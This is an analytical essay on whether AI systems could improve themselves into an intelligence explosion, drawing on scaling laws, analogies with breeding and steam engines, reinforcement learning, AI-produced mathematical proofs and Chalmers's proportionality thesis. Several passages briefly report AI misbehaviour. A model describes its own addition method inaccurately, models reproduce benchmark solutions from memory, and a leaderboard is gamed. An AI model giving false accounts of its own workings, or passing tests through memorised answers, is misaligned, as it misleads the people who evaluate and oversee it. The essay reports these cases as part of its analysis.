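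Sutton agreed with Landgrebe and Smith about the complexity of minds, whose contents he called "irredeemably complex". He drew the opposite conclusion, that researchers should stop trying to write those contents down and instead build methods that can find them. If he is right, Aleksander's complete psychology would not even be useful to a designer. But Sutton was generalising from a handful of fields, and people had to invent the general methods, often with some idea of why they should work.

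The year after Sutton's essay, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the network, the training text and the computing power grow. Such regularities are known as scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one in 2022 to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the average penalty per token, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a penalty of 1.99. The formula gives 1.94 for a network a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes a similar amount of computing. The team trained that network, called it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests. Researchers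 at Epoch AI later corrected the fitted constants, but this did not change the advice to use smaller networks and more text.

People planned this improvement in advance without a theory of what either network was doing, which counts against Aleksander. It does not show much about whether machines can surpass people, because the 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text itself, so the best possible result by this measure is perfect imitation.

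The formula does not describe skills either, so a fall in error from 1.99 to 1.94 could reflect better spelling or better chemistry. Skills can also appear abruptly while the error falls smoothly. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps, and the chance of getting each one right rises gradually from 50% to 90%. The chance of a correct answer then rises from about 0.1% to 35%, so a skill that seemed absent appears. This arithmetic explains some of the suddenness, but not why the network got better at the steps or which skill will come next. Builders who rely on scaling laws can predict roughly how far their spending will reduce the error, but they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

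### Sheep and steam engines

Engineers and farmers have often improved things before anyone could explain them. In the eighteenth century, the English farmer Robert Bakewell transformed his sheep by mating close relatives that had the traits he wanted. He hired out his rams so that he could compare their offspring on many farms. He did this long before Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists ignored those laws until 1900. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began to sow maize only from the ears richest in oil. Over a hundred generations, the oil content rose from about 5% to about 20%, far outside the range in the original crop.

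Genetics later let breeders predict the results of selection. In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the heritability of the trait, and R is the gain in the next generation. If the chosen cows give 10 litres more than average and h² is 0.3, their daughters should give 3 litres more than average. A breeder can use the equation to tell when selection will be a waste of time. More recently, DNA tests have let dairy breeders choose bulls without waiting years for their daughters to give milk.

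The steam engine followed a similar course. From 1811, mine engineers in Cornwall published monthly tables of how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. They copied whatever did well, and by the 1840s average performance had more than tripled. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, but hardly anyone read it, and thermodynamics took shape only around 1850. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith themselves list steam engines among the systems that people cannot fully analyse mathematically.

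Engineers learned from the theory that no engine can turn more than 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures at which it takes in heat and gives it out. With steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 26%. Engineers could now see how much room for improvement was left, and that only a bigger difference in temperature would raise the limit, but nobody has a comparable formula for intelligence.

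### When tests have to replace theory

The idea of using selection to build something cleverer than oneself predates Good's argument. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, said that work on machines to solve problems "beyond the human intellect" could start at once. He regarded problem-solving as selecting well from many possibilities. On that view, builders need not know how to make a better mind, but there must be some way to recognise one.

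Skeptics can reasonably reply that the Cornish engineers could weigh coal and the Illinois researchers could measure oil, but there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. Without a theory, progress depends entirely on tests that tell better designs from worse ones, and those tests become less reliable over time. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that AI companies long used to advertise their models. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

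Memorised answers raise a score and tests that reject correct programs lower it, yet Landgrebe and Smith treat both as evidence that the models are worse than they seem. Either fault can mislead a builder who uses the score as a guide. A score also stops being a good measure when people make it their target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study of a popular ranking in which visitors vote for the better of two answers. The study found that some companies had privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best.

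Even a perfect test may lead builders to a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse although a much better design exists. Early steam engines cooled the whole cylinder at every stroke to condense the steam and then had to heat it again. No adjustment to the valves or the piston could avoid that waste. James Watt avoided it in 1765 by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, after working out where the heat was going. He had a partial theory, though not thermodynamics, and builders might have taken a very long time to find the same design by tinkering alone.

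Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, wrote that attempts to build a program that learns and improves itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century, and that critics called this hope the "bootstrap fallacy". This objection does not restore Aleksander's claim, because Watt needed to understand only one fault. It does suggest that progress without theory will be uneven and may stop for a while at a point nobody can foresee.

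### How much the builders know, and how much the machine would have to

Builders are trying to find out what their networks do. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside a model called Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity that represented Texas and led to the answer Austin. Replacing that activity with the corresponding activity for California changed the answer to Sacramento. To add two numbers, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another, but when they asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

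The team said their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only part of what happened. Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was shifting from the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks to narrower problems with practical uses. Like Watt, researchers can use this kind of work to find a particular fault, but it has not produced a general theory of why training makes networks intelligent.

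If AI systems take over the design work, Aleksander's demand for self-knowledge applies to them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue for a version of it. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's view that machines below a critical level of complexity can only make machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make more complex ones. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carries a blueprint of itself. It copies the blueprint, builds a new machine from one copy and attaches the other to that machine.

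Zhang and colleagues base self-improvement on simulation rather than building. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can obtain its own code and simulate itself for a limited number of steps. With one added part that evaluates the result and another that changes the code, the program can revise itself, including the parts that do the revising. Zhang and colleagues call the ability to self-simulate "introspection", and conjecture that a system can sustain this process without human help only if it starts with that ability. In their view, existing language models have at most a partial form of it. As evidence, they cite models whose answers stopped improving after a few rounds of self-criticism, and self-modifying programs that still rely on outside tests.

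The formal construction shows that introspective programs are possible, but there is less evidence that improvement requires them. The studies of self-criticism date from 2023 and 2024 and used much weaker models. The analogy with von Neumann's machine also counts against the requirement, since Zhang and colleagues explain that the machine could evolve if random errors entered its blueprint and the better offspring survived, which takes a blueprint but no self-simulation. An AI system designing a successor does not need introspection either, because it can read the training recipe and run experiments on another copy, as its human builders do. The description of Claude's addition does suggest that a model's reports about itself would be a poor guide to redesigning it. But introspection would not remove the need for tests, because Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in their formal setting,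 no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement.

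## Whether a system trained on human work can surpass it

Builders may be able to improve a system without a theory of intelligence, but the result depends on what they reward. Since text prediction rewards only a match with what people wrote, many skeptics conclude that a system trained this way can approach the human level but never pass it:

1. Training adjusts the system until its output matches human output.
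2. A perfect match performs no better than its source.
3. So this kind of training cannot take the system beyond the human level.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove an exact version of this. Suppose that k experts answer the same questions, and that a model learns to give each answer exactly as often as they do. If the experts' average scores are R₁ to Rₖ, the model's average score is

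(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k,

which cannot be higher than the best expert's score, and is lower if the experts differ in skill.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question and that people use the model's predictions unaltered. Either assumption can fail in practice. The proof also doesn't cover training that rewards something other than resemblance to human work. A more basic question is how much ability a model needs to predict people at all.

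### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it (GPTs are OpenAI's language models). Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that processes text from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows, which is far harder. Scientists who write up an experiment record what their instruments showed, while a model has to predict the result. Predicting errors can also take more skill than the writer has, since anyone who can predict exactly which mistakes a student will make probably knows the subject better than the student does.

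Some readers objected that Yudkowsky's comparison was invalid, because the brain also predicts its sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the human level. This seems right, and it answers the view that a model has nothing left to learn from human text once it is as clever as the people who wrote it.

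A real model may still not learn these things. Another reader objected in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a network of feasible size may never get that good at prediction. No known method factors a product of two 300-digit primes in a reasonable time, so a model will keep incurring the penalty for predicting the factors badly. Passages that require superhuman insight are also a small part of all text, so predicting them correctly barely lowers the average penalty that training reduces. Even a model with superhuman abilities might not show them, because the most likely continuation of a mediocre essay is also mediocre.

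### Pooling many people's judgements

A crowd can be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose that eleven people vote on a yes-or-no question, that each has a 60% chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways of choosing k voters out of eleven. With 101 such voters the chance is about 98%.

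Errors that the voters share do not cancel. Suppose 30% of questions contain a trap that fools everybody, and each voter answers the others correctly six times in seven. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall, but the majority can never do better than 70%, however many people vote. Where most people are wrong, pooling lowers accuracy. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of eleven people is right about 25% of the time. A model that pools human opinion should therefore remove individual mistakes but keep those shared by a whole field.

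Language models can pool judgements without a vote. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the good move and the rest divide evenly among four blunders. A faithful imitator plays the good move 40% of the time. Lowering a setting called temperature shifts probability towards the most likely moves. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 0.5 the good move's share rises to 64%, and as τ approaches zero its share approaches 100%.

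Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the website Lichess. They trained transformers to predict game records one character at a time, using only games by players up to a certain rating. They never gave the models the rules or showed them the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the gain from lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

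The team's explanation is that random mistakes account for the difference between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but not for all of the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Consistent with this, they found less variety in the stronger group's moves. So pooling removed blunders but does not seem to have taught the models anything about chess that their sources lacked, and the best models still played like ordinary amateurs. The team made the same point and added that the effect is no evidence that a model could devise solutions that a human expert could not.

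Pooling achieves more when people know different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on texts by simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the experts' correct answers agreed while their errors were scattered. Even when people share misconceptions, a model can do well if they write mostly about what they know, as when most of the text about contract law comes from lawyers. Abreu and colleagues also studied questions that no single expert could answer because each knew only one of the two facts required.

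Combining two known facts can lead to a discovery. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation, have unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had read both groups of papers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. A system that has read everything could presumably find many such connections, but only between facts that somebody has already written down.

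### When copying fails

A system that copies an expert's answers does not always gain the expert's ability. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained several smaller language models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap between their original ability and ChatGPT's. They had learned its confident, orderly style, which was enough to impress the raters, but not its accuracy. Starting with a better base model helped much more than adding more examples.

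Later imitators did better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its model R1, most of which included the full reasoning. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. Examples that show the working seem to pass on more of the ability than examples that show only the answer. The smaller model still scored slightly below R1, as a skeptic would expect.

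### Learning from outcomes

The argument's first step no longer holds when developers reward a system for succeeding instead of for resembling human work. The best-known case is the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee.

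For comparison with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. So imitating human play did limit how well the network played. Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because every game has a clear winner and a computer can easily play more games.

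Language models still need some imitation first, since random characters would practically never solve a mathematics problem. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a text predictor, with automatic checks and no human examples of reasoning. Its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and taking its most common answer over many attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

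Learning from outcomes may also correct a weakness that the AI researcher Yann LeCun sees in text predictors. According to a reader of Yudkowsky's post, LeCun argues that a model trained on human text learns to continue human text, but has to continue its own when it writes at length. If it wrongly writes that a queen was captured in a chess game, it has to continue from a situation that no chess book describes, and further mistakes become more likely. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, including the bad ones, so it can reward the model for recovering from a mistake.

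Developers can also apply selection without retraining the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs and scores each version, and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires when applied repeatedly. This approach can work even if most proposals are useless, as long as the scoring picks out the rare improvement.

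### What reinforcement learning adds

A skeptic can answer that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already had from imitation. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this by giving models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Most of the trained models' successful reasoning was also of a kind the base models were already fairly likely to produce.

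Both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because it makes the model favor methods that often work. With one attempt at each problem, average success rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

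Other researchers disputed the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that, given hundreds of attempts, a base model often reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept their lead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks than usual. It succeeded on some of those tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

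The dispute depends partly on what counts as a new ability. A model that gives some probability to every token would eventually write any proof by chance. Suppose that a proof takes 1,000 steps and that a base model gets each step right 95% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 5 in 10²³, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99.9%, the chance of completing the proof rises to 37%. It would be strange to deny that the trained model has gained an ability. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence that the training they studied mostly sharpened existing skills, but it does not establish a limit on what longer training can do.

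### Transmitting and innovating

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik objects more broadly that language models are cultural technologies, like writing, printing and libraries. These transmit what people have found out and can help them make discoveries, but make none themselves. Children, by contrast, find things out by acting on the world and revising their theories about it. In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik described an experiment in which people and models had to draw a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses, or a teapot with a round base, which would work. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and most of the models did so less often. Those models are now old, but Gopnik's distinction between transmitting knowledge and discovering it does not depend on them.

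David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton accept much of this diagnosis and propose a remedy. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that good human data is running out and that it cannot contain what nobody has discovered. A machine trained to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton want machines to learn the same way, continually, from the results of their own actions. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

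### Results that nobody had written down

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of Gopnik's distinction, if they really are open. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful but counts as transmission under Gopnik's distinction.

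On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of these groups and special cases for another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them.

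About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable. He worried more about the proofs without Lean versions and expected some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

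Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The Lean proof can also differ from the written argument. In September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the accompanying paper did not match, though Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, also alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denied.

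The strongest evidence concerns the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that checkers written by different teams are unlikely to share a bug.

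No one had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude could not have copied one. It is harder to judge how much of the credit belongs to Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge says he started by combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The work took about six weeks, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and his is the only account of who did what. But if it is even roughly accurate, a system trained on human work went beyond what its expert partner could do.

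Skeptics might say that such systems only recombine human ideas very quickly. That description fits another of OpenAI's results fairly well. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical basis of much of particle physics, is logically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no such starting point for the other half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

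The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is harder to explain away as recombination. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. Alpöge's proof also builds on earlier work, but so do the proofs that people find unaided, so building on earlier work does not distinguish recombination from discovery. There are also early signs of reusable tools. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the late-November results in the theory of computation share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are many-dimensional arrays of numbers. At the time, no full review of the main proof by human experts was public.

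### Questions without an answer key

A computer can check a Lean proof, but it cannot check most human work in the same way. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that training a model on its own output works in mathematics and programming but degrades where answers cannot be checked. They rank formal proof checkers as the strongest training signal and a model's assessment of itself as the weakest. In one study they cite, nine models revised literary translations. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Gains in how well the translations conveyed the original were smaller and less consistent.

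Many of the proofs in OpenAI's manuscripts are formally correct, but Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. A model can use Lean to check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a reader will learn anything from it. But OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data, so it may not have tried hard to make them readable.

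The choice of a research question is harder to score than the quality of writing. A question's value may take years to become clear, it depends on what other people do with the answer, and nobody finds out what the researchers would have achieved by choosing another. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games in three days. If it takes two years to judge a research programme, a laboratory that runs 1,000 programmes at once gets 500 verdicts a year. It would need almost 10,000 years to collect 4.9 million.

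Developers could instead train a model to agree with experts about which questions are promising. The argument for a ceiling would apply again, because pooling the experts' judgments would remove individual whims but keep shared prejudices. Developers could also reward a substitute such as citations, but a model might learn to attract citations without discovering anything useful. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what to evaluate as a separate problem from evaluating it, and better checkers would not solve the problem of choosing.

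There is a little evidence that models can already pose good questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had thought of some of the problems itself, because the problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. The company published only the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so even if the mathematicians are right, the good taste may have come partly from the people who chose the results.

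Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything people can test definitively, including making better AI. *Understanding AI* expresses more doubt, and describes hypothetical models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Designing a successor involves both kinds of task. An automatic test can show within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may take years to learn whether a new approach to AI was worth pursuing.

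## Whether a better mind can design a better mind

Suppose developers build a machine that is better than people at every part of AI design, including choosing what to work on. Good's argument strongly supports the claim that this machine could design a machine better than itself, but gives much less support to the steps after that.

### One step and many

Let I(x) be the intelligence of a designer x, and let D(x) be the intelligence of the best machine that x can design. Call the first greater-than-human machine M₁. Good's step then fits on one line:

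D(M₁) > D(people) ≥ I(M₁).

So M₁ can design a more intelligent machine, M₂. To show that M₂ can do the same, we must also assume that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer. Then D(M₂) is greater than D(M₁), which is at least I(M₂), so M₂ can also design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same holds for every later machine.

The series now rises forever, but it may never pass a fixed limit. Suppose D(x) = 1 + I(x)/2 and M₁ has an intelligence of 1. If every machine designs the best successor it can, their levels are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than its maker, and more intelligent machines are always better designers, but none reaches 2. Good's premises are all true in this example, even though there is no explosion.

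Chalmers fills the gap with the proportionality thesis. In its exact form, it says that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

D(a)/D(b) ≥ I(a)/I(b).

If the thesis is true, a designer who is 10% more intelligent than another can design something at least 10% more intelligent than the other's best design. The thesis is false in the example above, where M₂ is 50% more intelligent than M₁ but its best design is only 17% more intelligent than M₁'s best design.

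If the thesis is true, and M₁ is 10% more intelligent than its makers, then M₂ can be at least 10% more intelligent than M₁, and so on. Intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. Even this growth need not be explosive. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich. The account takes 463 years to grow a hundredfold. Forty-nine generations of AI would take 49 weeks if each took a week, and 490 years if each took ten years.

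### Gains that shrink

An objection by McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, is that a series of exponentially shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers had given an example of such a series himself, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so intelligence never gets more than about 21% above where it started, and the first three generations provide most of that.

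Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of the series, under which each machine must exceed its maker by at least δ, the margin by which M₁ exceeded its own makers. A series that meets this condition cannot level off. This answers the formal objection, but it doesn't make an explosion any more likely. If M₁ is 10% better than its makers but can design only a 5% improvement, the machine it designs does not qualify as a successor, and the series ends at M₁. The argument therefore depends entirely on the premise that every machine in the series will have a successor, and that premise rests on the proportionality thesis.

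The journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary after a miscommunication, and he later made a corrected version available. He also appealed to the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If it is true, some problems have solutions that a program can check quickly but that no program can always find quickly. But a machine could vastly outperform people without solving such problems quickly, and McDermott reportedly accepted this reply.

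Whether a series of gains has a limit matters less than how large the gains are at first and how fast they shrink. Suppose that the first gain is 100% and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before. This series passes 100 times the starting level in the ninth generation and levels off at about 3,500 times. Now suppose that the nth gain is 10% divided by n, so that the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. This series has no limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. A skeptic therefore has to argue that the gains start small or shrink fast. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of AI system and for a limited number of generations, perhaps fewer than a hundred.

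He expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods instead of getting less and less out of an old one. Besides "hill-climbing", or improvement by small steps, they could use "hill-leaping", where a designer sees a promising kind of design unlike the current one and goes straight to it. Watt's separate condenser is a fair example. By contrast, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to AI development but that friction will grow as developers add more agents and computing power. It cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Gains would also shrink if intelligence had an upper limit. Chollet has compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes the post in which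 he did so and mostly rejects it.

All these percentages presuppose a scale of intelligence. If three machines score 100, 110 and 121, each is 10% better than the last. If we take logarithms of the scores, the same machines get 2, 2.041 and 2.083, so the gains are only about 2% and shrinking. Chalmers acknowledges that for any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He therefore allows only scales that agree well with our intuitive judgements. We can judge intuitively that a person is far more intelligent than a mouse, but intuition is very little help in judging whether one AI system is 10% more intelligent than another, so the thesis is hard to test directly.

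### The superteacher

After a talk in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Hardly anybody expects teachers to produce ever better teachers. Socrates taught Plato, Plato taught Aristotle, and Aristotle taught Alexander the Great, but Alexander is not known as a teacher. Chalmers doubts that we could produce a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better in turn, since the brain's capacity may eventually limit what teaching can achieve.

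Good's first step, however, works just as well for teachers as for machines. If we did produce a superteacher, that person could teach someone to be a better teacher still. The parody shows how little follows from the first step, and that a defender of the intelligence explosion needs some reason to think that AI design is different from teaching. Two plausible reasons are that the designer of an AI system can use a larger network and can copy over much of what an earlier system learned, whereas each pupil has a brain of roughly the same size and has to learn everything from the beginning. These differences suggest that improvement could go on for longer in AI than in teaching, but they do not show that the gains would stay proportionate.

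### Turing and the average person

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He thinks 10% increases in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains of much more than 10% in the next generation. As an example, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing's designs led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing important.

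Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then, because they deny only that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad uses population to show how misleading early growth can be. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. But it is now about eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

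Thorstad also says that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design things. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. Describing the example purely in terms of design ability doesn't help, because it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves, and his achievements suggest that he was a far better designer than the average person rather than a slightly better one.

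The point about early discoveries seems right to me for this example, but it does not count against the thesis, since a single observation is equally poor evidence that returns will fall. The example is also weak as a measurement because the thesis compares ratios, and calculating how many times better Turing's designs were than nothing of importance would require dividing by zero.

The charge of confusion is less damaging. Turing's contemporaries differed from him in training and interests as well as in intelligence, and most of them never tried to design a computer. Developers can give every system in a series the same training and task. Among such similar systems, intelligence might predict design ability much better than it does among people.

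### Capacities that amplify themselves

Chalmers also has a version of his argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying capacity, G, and his example is the ability to program. A capacity is self-amplifying if people can create systems with more of it than they have themselves, and if any increase in a system's G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the best system it can create. The argument from the proportionality thesis then works as before, with G in place of intelligence.

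This avoids disputes about what intelligence is, but an explosion of programming ability might give us superb programs and little else. The argument also depends on a correlation between G and some capacity we care about, H, such as the ability to do science. Chalmers requires only a loose correlation, in which a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. If a hundredfold increase in scientific ability required a thousandfold increase in programming ability, and programming ability grew 10% a generation, it would take 73 generations, compared with 49 if the two abilities grew in proportion.

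The correlation can also be indirect. In another of Chalmers's examples, a better programmer may be no happier than a worse one but may be better at creating happy systems. Similarly, a series of machines focused only on programming could produce a brilliant scientist as an offshoot.

Programming is no longer an obvious candidate for G, though. When Chalmers wrote, it was natural to suppose that a better programmer would write a better program for writing programs. Today a language model gets its programming ability mostly from its training, and the code that runs the training is only one ingredient. A machine that wrote this code perfectly might make the training cheaper without making the resulting model a better programmer. A self-amplifying capacity would have to include choosing data, training tasks and experiments, so the best candidate is probably the whole of AI research. That makes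 the correlation with science easier to believe but the self-amplification harder to show, because it is much harder to train models to do some parts of research than others.

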